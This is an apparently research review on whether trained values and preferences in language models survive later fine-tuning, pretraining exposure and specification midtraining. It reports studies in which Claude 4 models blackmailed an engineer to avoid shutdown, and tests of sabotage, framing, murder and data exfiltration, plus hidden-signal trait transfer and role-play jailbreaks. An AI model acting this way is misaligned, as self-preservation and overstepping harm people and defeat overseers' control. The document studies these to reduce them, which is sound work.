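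and when most are Republican, the subtraction goes the other way. Suppose 60% of the examples are Democratic and the model gives 72 Democratic answers and 28 Republican ones. Its agreement score is .72, which is what Llama reached after SFT on that mixture, and its amplification score is .12.

The average score was positive, indicating amplification, in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training path. For Llama on party, it was .14 after SFT alone and .18 after SFT then DPO. It was close to zero only when GRPO came after both SFT and DPO.

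Some amplification is expected when a model has to choose one answer. If it had learned that the Democratic answer to every question was right 60% of the time, it would choose that answer every time and its agreement score would be 1. When the team used the probabilities of all the options instead of only the top choice, amplification shrank on every path, most after SFT, but didn't disappear. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores roughly matched the mixture.

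Models trained on more Democratic answers also gave more Democratic answers to the questions kept out of training, although the effect was smaller and levelled off once one party supplied more than about 70% of the examples. This suggests that the models had learned something general about each party's views.

Another test casts doubt on that. The researchers reversed the order of the answer options without retraining the models, and in most cases the effect of the mixture also reversed: more Democratic training went with fewer Democratic answers. The models had apparently learned more about which option numbers to give than about which opinions to express. Labeling the options with letters instead of numbers also weakened the effect, sharply on some paths.

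This seriously limits all the study's other findings. The "opinions" that later training removed or left in place are largely habits of answering a questionnaire, and later training might have a different effect on a view that a model would defend in an essay. Even essays would give only a partial check, since *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* found weak correlations between the values that models expressed in two long formats.

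### Which methods could undo a preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether further training could remove an existing preference. They started with eleven Llama models, each trained by SFT on a different party mixture, with agreement scores from .00 to .99. They then varied the mixture in the final stage of training and looked for the point at which each model became equally likely to side with either party.

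A second round of SFT brought all eleven models to balance when 40% to 60% of the examples were Democratic. It worked just as well for Qwen and OLMo. How strongly a model had leaned beforehand made little difference.

DPO kept more of the earlier preference. On balanced data, the models stayed close to where they started. A model whose SFT data was entirely Republican still leaned Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic examples, became neutral at 70%, and became Democratic at 80%.

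*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result from applying DPO twice with different aims. A model trained first to be harmless and then to be helpful kept about 76% of its measured preference for harmless responses. A model trained in the opposite order kept about 31% of its preference for helpful ones. The second round of DPO weakened the earlier preference in both cases, but the amount lost depended heavily on which aim came first.

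GRPO couldn't move the fully Republican model out of the Republican range even when every target answer was Democratic. The formula for the advantage suggests this is because GRPO can strengthen an answer only if the model already gives it sometimes. If all eight answers in a group are Republican, they all score zero, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from them. A model that gives the Democratic answer once in a thousand tries will include it in only about one in 125 groups.

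Models trained with both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to bring to balance. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models never reached balance under any mixture. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0. At most two models in each family failed when a single round of DPO or GRPO followed SFT.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. On the longer paths, both earlier stages used the starting mixture, so these models had already had two rounds of training on the preference that the final stage was meant to remove. As in Bhatia and colleagues' study, SFT also had a much higher learning rate, here 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, which may explain much of why it changed opinions more.

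### Forty examples from the other side

The main experiment compared models that had reached the same political leaning through different training. Liu and colleagues began with three Llama models whose first stage of SFT had used all-Republican, balanced or all-Democratic data. These models had agreement scores of .00, .51 and .98, respectively. The researchers then trained them for one or two further stages on different mixtures, producing 297 models. They classed a model as Republican if its agreement score was below .4, Democratic if it was above .6, and neutral in between.

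They then trained each model on 40 examples labelled with the answers of the party it disagreed with. These examples came from the questions kept aside, so the test was whether the change would spread to the questions in the original training. They measured it with the flip rate:

flip rate = answers that switched to the other side / answers on the model's own side beforehand

For example, suppose a model gave 80 Democratic answers and 20 Republican ones. If 20 of the Democratic answers became Republican, its flip rate would be 0.25, because the answers that were already Republican don't count. The table gives the average flip rates, with the number of models in brackets.

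| First stage | Final side | Two-stage paths | Three-stage paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | .20 (23) | .25 (43) |
| Democratic | Democratic | .26 (20) | .28 (43) |
| Neutral | Republican | .36 (15) | .44 (29) |
| Neutral | Democratic | .29 (15) | .41 (31) |
| Republican | Democratic | .37 (8) | .83 (12) |
| Democratic | Republican | .35 (9) | .62 (13) |

On the three-stage paths, models that ended on the side they started on changed about a quarter of their answers. Models that had switched sides changed well over half, and those that had moved from Republican to Democratic changed more than four-fifths. An agreement score alone wouldn't have shown this difference. On the two-stage paths, the difference was in the same direction but much smaller.

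The consistent models may have been steadier simply because they had more training on one party's answers. A model that went from Democratic to Democratic had usually trained on Democratic answers at least twice, while one that switched might have done so only once. Models with a neutral first stage help to separate the effect of consistency from that of extra training, because that stage favoured neither party. On two-stage paths, models that ended Republican had nearly the same flip rate whether they had started neutral (.36) or Democratic (.35), so the extra training could explain why the consistent models were steadier. On three-stage paths, models that had switched sides were clearly less stable than those that had started neutral, which is better evidence that the earlier, conflicting training still had an effect.

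The method used in the last stage matters as well. These are the flip rates for two-stage paths that ended in SFT or DPO:

| Last stage and final side | Same side first | Neutral first | Other side first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Democratic | .12 | .18 | .21 |
| SFT, Republican | .19 | .17 | .24 |
| DPO, Democratic | .34 | .35 | .63 |
| DPO, Republican | .24 | .50 | .48 |

Models that had switched sides through SFT were only a little easier to change than consistent ones, while those that had switched through DPO flipped about twice as often as consistent ones. I think SFT mostly replaced the old preference, while DPO covered it up and left it easy to restore, much like the "spurious" forgetting that Hou and colleagues describe. None of the three-stage paths included a second round of SFT, which probably explains part of the gap between the two columns in the earlier table.

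In another test, the researchers undid half of the weight changes from the last stage. On three-stage paths, this flipped 57% of answers from models that had switched from Republican to Democratic, 21% from models that had switched the other way, and no more than 6% from consistent models. This result is less informative than it seems, because undoing half of a reversal moves a model back towards its old side. In tests that used prompts instead of training, models with a clear first-stage preference were generally harder to sway than those that had started out neutral.

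The exact flip rates warrant caution for several reasons. The groups differ in size, and all 297 models descend from the same three SFT models, so a quirk in one of those three could affect a whole row of the table. "Democratic" covers every agreement score from just above .6 to 1, and the models that switched may have been closer to the boundary. The table also omits the middle stage of three-stage paths. In each group counted as consistent, 9 of the 43 models were trained entirely on the other party's answers during that stage.

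Models that ended up neutral don't fit the pattern neatly either. On three-stage paths, their flip rate was .84 if they had started Republican and .26 if they had started Democratic. One group had 11 models and the other had 10.

The general result did hold for the other two models. Changing the first-stage preference raised the flip rate from .20 to .55 for Qwen and from .26 to .64 for OLMo. But these runs covered only party, and all three models have about 8 billion parameters or slightly fewer. Nobody has yet repeated the test on a much larger model or on opinions expressed in ordinary conversation.

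### Matched models that lost different amounts

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) matched its models more closely. The researchers took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model early in pretraining and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of what it had already processed. One copy trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. Both then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

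After SFT, the two models scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following. The same round of DPO then lowered the web-text model's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety-text model's by 24.0. A round of GRPO that taught them to find greatest common divisors lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. The models' different training histories, which had barely affected their scores after SFT, therefore changed how much refusal behaviour they lost, even when the later training was unrelated to refusals.

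This fits the idea that a value lasts better when different stages of training support it, but not every supportive text worked. Writing about how AI systems ought to behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, yet gave no consistent protection. The safety text also worked better when it came last. When Lu and colleagues gave two models the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders, DPO cut refusals on one test by 2.6 points if the safety text came second and by 12.7 points if it came first. We would expect the opposite if values learned earlier were always more durable.

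The effect may be small in practice, because 500 million tokens are a tiny share of a full pretraining run. When the researchers added them after about 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion, the protection fell from 9.1 points to about half a point. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, so a broad tendency to refuse persisted rather than better judgement about danger.

Two models can behave alike and still respond differently to the same training, possibly because they compute similar answers in different ways. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of small image-recognition networks began with identical weights, learned tasks in opposite orders and then received the same further training. They came to perform alike, but their internal representations remained measurably different. The study doesn't show that such differences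 explain the results for language models, but it makes the explanation plausible.

### Passing opinions to another model

A model's opinions can also spread to other models through distillation, in which a "student" model trains on answers written by a "teacher". Liu and colleagues had pairs of teachers with opposite opinions answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, none of which asked for opinions. The teachers' agreement scores differed by an average of 62.8 points on the questions covered in training. Their students' scores differed in the same direction, but by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. The students trained on wrong answers as well as right ones, so they may have picked up some of their teachers' habits from the mistakes. *Imprinting* (2026) avoids this problem by giving students only correct answers to the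 same questions from each teacher. Other experiments make some transfer believable. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a teacher's preference for owls, for example, can pass to a student through lists of numbers alone. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that such preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, pretraining data, sizes or designs, but usually much more weakly. Among students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order.

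## Values introduced during pretraining

Lu and colleagues found that a little extra pretraining text can change how much refusal behaviour a model later loses, so a developer might be able to make a value last longer by introducing it before post-training. Several groups tested this in 2026. Early exposure often made what a model had learned more durable, but in one important test it gave refusals no clear protection, and starting at the beginning wasn't always best.

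### Equal scores, unequal forgetting

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small models in three stages. They pretrained each model on C4, a large collection of web text, then post-trained it on a much smaller specialised collection, such as texts about music. They then fine-tuned it on something else, such as chemistry, as a customer might adapt a finished model without caring what it knew about music. Most of the models had 135 million parameters and trained on about 10 billion tokens. The researchers repeated the main tests with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens.

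The quantity they varied was the mixing fraction λ (lambda), the share of the music texts that they also mixed into pretraining. If λ is 0, the model first meets the music texts in post-training. If it is 1, the model has already read all of them once by then. They measured the loss on music texts kept out of training at two points:

immediate loss = loss on music right after post-training

retained loss = loss on music after the chemistry fine-tuning

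Post-training continued until the loss on music stopped improving. The immediate loss was then almost the same for every value of λ, but the retained loss fell steadily as λ rose, with music collections of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. A developer who tested these models right after post-training would not have seen that they would forget at different rates.

The models with a higher λ had also trained on more music text in total. To remove that advantage, Feng and colleagues split a fixed set of music texts between the two stages, so that every model trained on each text exactly once. With 300 million tokens and a λ of .25, a model trained on 75 million during pretraining and 225 million during post-training. The immediate loss was lowest when all the music text was saved for post-training, but the retained loss was lower when some of it was used in pretraining. Feng and colleagues conclude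 that splitting the data between the stages gives the best retention. But they also say the retained loss fell consistently as the pretraining share rose, so the case for saving some data for post-training may rest partly on immediate performance.

Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate usually makes a model forget less, but the model also learns less of the new material. Feng and colleagues therefore tried many settings and compared the best trade-offs they found between new learning and retention. In models with 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the trade-off for all four combinations of datasets they tried. At 1 billion parameters, it helped with music and with a modern mixture of chat, code, mathematics and safety examples, but made no noticeable difference to retention with FLAN, an older instruction-following dataset.

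These experiments tested skills and subject knowledge, not values. They also measured how well a model predicts a certain kind of text, which may not track how the model behaves. A model could become slightly worse at predicting the wording of refusals and still refuse every time.

### Why early exposure might help

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer network that only multiplies and adds, so it can be analysed exactly. The network learns features, each with a strength. Some features have the same correct strength in all three stages. Others are active in every stage, but their correct strength differs between stages. Specialised features matter only for the post-training data, and neither the general text nor the customer's data activates them.

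The strength of a feature is the product of a weight in each layer:

strength = a × b

Each training step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a. If both are zero, neither can change. A feature missing at the end of pretraining therefore stays missing throughout post-training.

Pretraining on general text alone leaves the specialised features at essentially zero, because nothing in the text activates them. Suppose instead that music texts make up a share α of the pretraining data, and a specialised feature's correct strength for music is β. During pretraining the feature then behaves as if its strength were α × β, and the network learns it if that product is above a threshold. Even a small share of music texts can therefore be enough if the feature is strong. For example, if α is .02, β is 10 and the threshold is .1, the product is .2 and the network learns the feature.

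In post-training, the model without early exposure can get better at music only by changing the features that all three stages use. The model with early exposure can also use its specialised features. Chemistry fine-tuning then moves the shared features towards their correct strengths for chemistry, which undoes some of what the first model learned. It doesn't change the specialised features, so the second model keeps the music knowledge they hold.

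Real networks start from random weights, so a missing feature could still develop during post-training. The protection also depends on later data not changing the specialised features, which is plausible for music and chemistry. But honesty is relevant to almost any conversation, and training that rewarded lying would presumably change the same features that make a model honest. If the theory applies to values, early exposure should protect them much better from unrelated training than from training that opposes them.

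Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they couldn't change. They treated an example as familiar from pretraining if the base model already predicted it well. After fine-tuning on 52 million tokens of chemistry, the model forgot familiar SFT examples about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones it had learned equally well beforehand. This fits the theory, although familiar examples may also be simpler in ways that make them easier to retain.

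### A character from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) exposed a model to values during pretraining. They wrote a constitution, a document of numbered principles for an AI assistant, and had another language model write short first-person reflections on pretraining documents, citing the relevant principles. They inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, preceded by the marker that would later open the assistant's turn in a conversation. The model then learned to predict the documents and the reflections in the ordinary way.

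About a tenth of the documents got a reflection. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier labelled harmful and half from harmless ones. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training data.

The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on reflections throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining (here the last tenth of pretraining), and one in both periods. For comparison, a standard model trained without reflections, and another trained without reflections or the harmful documents. All of them then went through SFT on the same 300,000 conversations, whose answers followed the constitution.

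The first two models were trained on the same reflections, which makes this unusually close to a fair test of timing. But one model received them throughout pretraining and the other only at the end, so the test doesn't compare early with late exposure. The learning rate also fell to zero during the last tenth of pretraining, so the late reflections may have changed the weights less.

Minder and colleagues evaluated the models in three ways:

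- Questions about the constitution offered four possible actions, only one of which complied with it.
- Moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted offered two actions. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available.
- Eight sets of harmful requests, many of them disguised or embedded in role-play, tested whether the model would comply. An attack counted as successful if any of five answers did, except in one set with its own scoring.

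The models trained with reflections from the start scored best on the constitution test and chose fewer risky actions in the dilemmas. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas all the other models put learning and creativity first. Adding reflections only in midtraining had little effect on the constitution test and didn't improve choices in the dilemmas, but it worked against harmful requests at least as well as including them from the start.

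On the dilemmas, starting at the first token instead of midtraining added about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger model, which was trained on five times as much data. The larger gain is encouraging for using the method at scale, but the comparison covers only two models, which differed in both parameter count and amount of data.

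Early values also had to connect with the assistant that post-training produced. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding. Much of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared when they kept the same SFT prompts but used the original answers instead of answers written to fit the constitution. They also tried removing every SFT example that cited a particular principle. The standard model then never cited that principle, but the model with reflections from the start still cited it 21% as often as it did after the full SFT, so it must have learned the principle in pretraining.

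### Sixty thousand chemistry samples

Minder and colleagues then trained each finished model on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry. Every model's scores fell on both value tests, but the models trained with reflections from the start still scored highest.

The chemistry test shows that the early-trained models ended up with better scores, which matters to a developer regardless of how fast the scores fell, but it doesn't show that their values eroded more slowly. If one model falls from 80 to 65 and another from 60 to 50, the first is still ahead but has lost more points.

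Refusals held up much less well. The models complied with about 2% of direct harmful requests before the chemistry training and between 20% and 60% afterwards, and reflections from the start gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples from post-training into the chemistry data brought compliance back to about 2% for every model and reversed most of the decline on the value tests. Replaying a small amount of safety data therefore did far more to preserve refusals than half a trillion tokens of annotated pretraining.

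Minder and colleagues infer that values sit deeper in the model than refusals. That may be true, and a later section covers why refusals are fragile, but they measured the two differently. The value tests compared the probabilities the models gave to fixed options. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer. In the refusal test, the models had to write the whole answer themselves. A model might give the honest option a higher probability and still write something dishonest when answering freely.

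The reflections may also have been poor training for refusals, because they expressed judgements about a text. Judging that bomb-making is wrong is different from turning down a request for instructions. If the models learned to refuse mainly in post-training, Feng and colleagues' theory would predict that chemistry could easily undo that learning. Adding refusals to the reflections may not help. When Minder and colleagues added reasons for refusing at the smaller scale, the model became less resistant to harmful requests, even before any further training.

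### When to begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added refusals to the pretraining data, rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers, and, for some models, inserted a tag that marked text as potentially unsafe. They started these interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token run and trained the model only on safe text until then. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

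With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied least with harmful requests, both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model that had read only safe text was the least safe of the four after pretraining. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. Starting from the first token was best only with a generation method that discards continuations likely to lead to the unsafe tag. That method depends on the model having learned precisely what the tag means, so more practice with the tag helped, as one would expect.

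Both Feng and colleagues and Minder and colleagues cite this study as evidence that earlier safety interventions work better, but that reading is too simple. The study also can't fully separate timing from quantity. A model that started seeing safety data 60% of the way through the run saw less than half as much of it as a model that saw it from the beginning. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer. That shows that quantity doesn't always help, but some intermediate quantity might be best regardless of when it is introduced.

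*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations only late in training could work nearly as well as adding them throughout, with much less data. One 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread over all of pretraining and midtraining. Another model of the same size was trained on 500 million tokens of them at the very end, mixed with an equal amount of replayed text. After identical post-training, the first model chose the misaligned action in 13.2% of test scenarios and the second in 15.2%.

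Late exposure may have worked so well here and so poorly on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas because the training documents differed. Tice and colleagues generated theirs from the scenarios in the test, with thousands of documents for each question, whereas Minder and colleagues' reflections were mostly about ordinary web pages. A short period of training at the end may be enough to teach a model what an AI should do in a familiar kind of situation, but learning to apply general principles to unfamiliar dilemmas may take longer. Developers who use midtraining on specifications of good conduct, which the next section covers, depend on late exposure working.

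### Strong learning and forgetting

It seems natural to expect that whatever a model learns most thoroughly will also last longest. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, report what looks like the opposite. They took 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog", and gave them invented names so that no model could already know them. They trained four models on statements about these concepts and then on a different dataset. For each concept they calculated:

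learning = score after the first stage − score before it

forgetting = score after the first stage − score after the second stage

The score is the raw number from which the model computes the probability of the correct ending to a statement. The models tended to forget a concept more if they had learned it more strongly.

Part of this correlation follows from how learning and forgetting are calculated. Both calculations use the score after the first stage, so any error that inflates that score raises both. A concept that gained more also had more to lose. If one concept gains 10 points and loses 4, while another gains 5 and loses 3, the first loses more points but keeps 60% of its gain, compared with 40% for the second. The result is a good reason not to assume that a strongly learned value will persist, but it doesn't show that teaching a value more thoroughly makes it fragile.

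Yao and colleagues' experiments on related concepts may be more useful for forecasting. GPT-2 Large gave the correct endings an average probability of .575 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, and .759 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 least similar. The other three models showed the same pattern. If values behave like concepts, training on material about tact or secrecy could weaken a model's honesty more than training on chemistry would, even if the material never argues against honesty. But Yao and colleagues taught these concepts together rather than one after another, and nobody has shown that the result extends to values.

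### The elasticity account

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave an earlier explanation of why post-training is fragile. It argued that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned from the larger dataset, normally the pretraining data.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. When new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

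size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for every dataset

Suppose a model has learned from a million pages of ordinary text and a thousand pages about safety. If later training worsens its fit to the ordinary text by 0.001, its fit to the safety pages worsens by 1. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end and pulled, where the looser spring, here the safety pages, stretches further.

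"Language Models Resist Alignment" tests two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. The researchers saved three copies of a model during SFT, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (.1719 against .1721 in one case). The loss might also be lower just because an earlier copy's answers are easier to predict.

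The second prediction, rebound, is that a model falls back faster the further post-training has moved it. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe or positive examples, then on up to 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores then dropped faster and ended up lower. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which would be a problem for developers if the trend continued at larger scales.

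Later work has given this account some support. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a base model, its aligned version and a version that became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The misaligned version assigned harmful answers probabilities similar to the base model's, which suggests that it had lost its alignment rather than learned new misbehaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses elasticity as its theoretical basis and extends it to individual training examples.

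After post-training, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The rates of misaligned choices stayed near their post-training levels and didn't return to those seen at the end of pretraining. This counts against the idea that any long stretch of further training moves a model back toward its pretrained behavior. It doesn't refute the rebound experiments, in which the later data directly opposed the earlier training.

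Feng and colleagues' fixed-budget result is a more basic problem for Ji and colleagues' theorem. The theorem describes a model that fits all its datasets jointly, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Taken literally, it implies that a model should retain what it learns from a music collection of a given size equally well whether it is trained on the collection during pretraining or afterwards, but in Feng and colleagues' experiment it didn't.

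In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found another effect that elasticity leaves out. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it with opposite training, and then taught the original behaviour again. The reversal was quick in both directions, from safe to unsafe and from misaligned to benign. For the third stage, they chose copies whose scores had returned to near their level before the first stage. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster these models relearned the behaviour, so they had not simply returned to their earlier state. This held for bad behaviour too, so a little bad data may bring back misbehaviour that a developer has trained out of a model, even if the model's scores are clean.

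The variety of the training data also mattered. Huang and colleagues taught models safety with four datasets, which ranged from answers built on one fixed template to answers in many styles. Among models that started with the same safety score, those trained on narrower datasets lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

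## Teaching reasons and specifications before alignment fine-tuning

Developers can train a model on thousands of good answers alone, or also on the reasons those answers are good. Parents have a similar choice when a child lies. They can punish the child or explain how a lie hurts the person who believes it, and many expect the explanation to have a more lasting effect.

Teaching a model the reasons for its values may widen generalisation, so that it behaves well in situations its training did not cover. It may also slow wash-out, the loss of those values under later training. For example, a model taught not to forge invoices has generalised the lesson if it also declines to fake a laboratory result. The lesson has persisted if the model still won't forge invoices after a customer has trained it on ten thousand document summaries. Either can happen without the other, and most of the evidence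 is about generalisation.

### Reasons and unfamiliar situations

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe several attempts to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the results in three scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

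The researchers first trained on about 10,000 transcripts of similar traps in which the assistant had behaved well, but the average rate of misbehaviour only fell from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about ethics and established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant avoided the trap in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to explain its choice in terms of its values. Training on the best version of the second set lowered the rate to about 3%.

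The most efficient training data was 3 million tokens of conversation, without traps, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The assistant's answers followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. This data worked as well as 85 million tokens of traps, and the resulting model did better on a broad automated audit. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

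Rewriting can improve an answer in several ways at once, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy tried to isolate it by training a small Qwen model to put the final answers to maths problems in a box. After training on examples alone, the model boxed about 10% of its answers to other kinds of question. When every example began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But when the examples began instead with an irrelevant sentence, which only described the question as one of a larger set, it still boxed 62.5%. They have no explanation for this, and it means that much of the apparent effect of a reason may come from something else in the example.

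Their test on animal welfare used fuller reasons. Two sets of answers made the same recommendations, such as moving a harmless spider outdoors, but gave different reasons. In one set, the reason was that spiders might be able to suffer, and in the other it was that killing them makes a mess. Models trained on the first set showed more concern for animals when they answered new questions, so they learned something from the reasons that they didn't learn from the recommendations.

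These successes may not extend very far. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic and had experience with much newer models, so the judgement carries weight, although it comes from a statement of research priorities rather than a measurement. Kutasov and colleagues had already found one sign of the problem. After training on the constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

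### Documents first, examples second

Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, puts the explanation of how a model should behave in a separate stage of training. Developers start with a specification, a document that describes the intended behavior. Another model writes many documents about the specification, and the model in training learns from them through ordinary next-token prediction. The model then goes through alignment fine-tuning, which is SFT on responses that follow the specification.

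The documents are useful because a set of examples usually fits more than one principle. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, illustrated this with an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a Charter, which favours crews that have had less work, regardless of price. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents. One copy's documents described dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another's described dispatchers who maximise profit.

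Both copies then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two principles always led to the same choice. In later tests where the principles conflicted, the first copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Since the examples were identical, the documents must have determined what each copy learned from them.

Documents were less effective as a substitute for examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the Charter's seven rules, and only the documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the Charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of the two rules with descriptions of the rules.

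A test with an invented programming language, "Python 4", produced a worse result. The documents taught eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, but the fine-tuning examples used only four. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size became less likely to follow the other four. Perhaps the examples taught the models that the unused rules were optional. If so, a developer who explains ten principles but demonstrates only five could weaken the other five, even if no example contradicts them.

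Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on documents about Claude's constitution together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail. The constitution applies to far more situations than the rules of an invented shipping company, and pretraining had presumably already taught the model much about kindness and honesty. Such values may be easier to extend to new cases than a rule about registry ranks.

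### The wash-out test

None of these experiments shows whether the values survive later training on something unrelated. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this directly with two checkpoints that Li and colleagues had released. Both started from Qwen3-32B and had learned to answer according to a philosophy of impermanence. Both had been through alignment fine-tuning, but only one had first been trained on documents about the specification.

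The philosophy is meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour, presumably because a model that accepts its own impermanence has less to protect. The test measured how often each model committed murder in one group of fictional scenarios and exfiltrated data (took it out without permission) in another, then averaged the two rates. Both checkpoints then received the same further SFT on ordinary instructions with Qwen's own answers. This data encouraged neither kind of misbehaviour.

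The share of the improvement that a checkpoint lost is

share lost = (rate after further training − rate before it) / (original Qwen's rate − rate before it)

At their worst points during further training, the checkpoint with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement from alignment training, and the midtrained one had lost 39%. Suppose alignment training lowers a model's misbehavior rate from 45% of scenarios to 5%. Losing 88% of that 40-point improvement would raise the rate to 40.2%, while losing 39% would raise it to 20.6%.

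This is a large difference, but each figure comes from a single training run. A second run with the same data in another random order might give quite different numbers, and the error bars cover only the uncertainty in the evaluation. Taking each model's worst point also favours extreme readings. Measurements can also vary a good deal between sessions. In one case, an apparent difference of 8.3 points between two models shrank to 0.2 when de la Fuente and Conmy tested them together. They did test the two washed checkpoints under the same conditions, and they describe the result as strong evidence of the direction of the effect, but not of its exact size.

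This comparison is also weak evidence that reasons slow wash-out. Claude Opus wrote the fine-tuning examples that both checkpoints shared and included its reasoning in them, so the model that lost 88% of its improvement had been taught with reasons too. The midtrained model had also been trained on documents about the specification, which gave it more training on the subject, in a second format and at an earlier stage. Any of these differences might have protected its improvement. In the experiments with music and chemistry texts, early exposure slowed forgetting even though the texts didn't include explanations of values.

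A cleaner test would give two models equally long sets of documents about the same conduct, one with the reasons and one without, then apply the same fine-tuning and further training to both, with several runs of each. No such test exists yet, but researchers could run one fairly soon because it would cost far less than pretraining a model.

### Adding the model's own answers

De la Fuente and Conmy found that training Qwen on Claude's answers made it much worse at GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, partly because it often failed to reach a final answer. They tried to prevent this with replay, training Qwen on 2,956 of its own answers to general questions alongside 9,963 of Claude's examples.

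| Training | Science questions answered correctly | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's examples only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's examples mixed with Qwen's own answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's examples first, Qwen's own answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Training Qwen on its own answers restored its skill both when the researchers mixed those answers with Claude's examples from the start and when they added them afterwards. But adding them afterwards erased nearly all the improvement in behaviour, which survived in the mixed run. This is probably because Qwen kept training on Claude's examples throughout the mixed run, whereas in the other run those examples ended before Qwen's answers began.

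The last row comes from a separate, earlier run, so the comparison is rough. The article gives two different murder rates for that run, 35% and 48%, but either would mean most of the improvement was lost.

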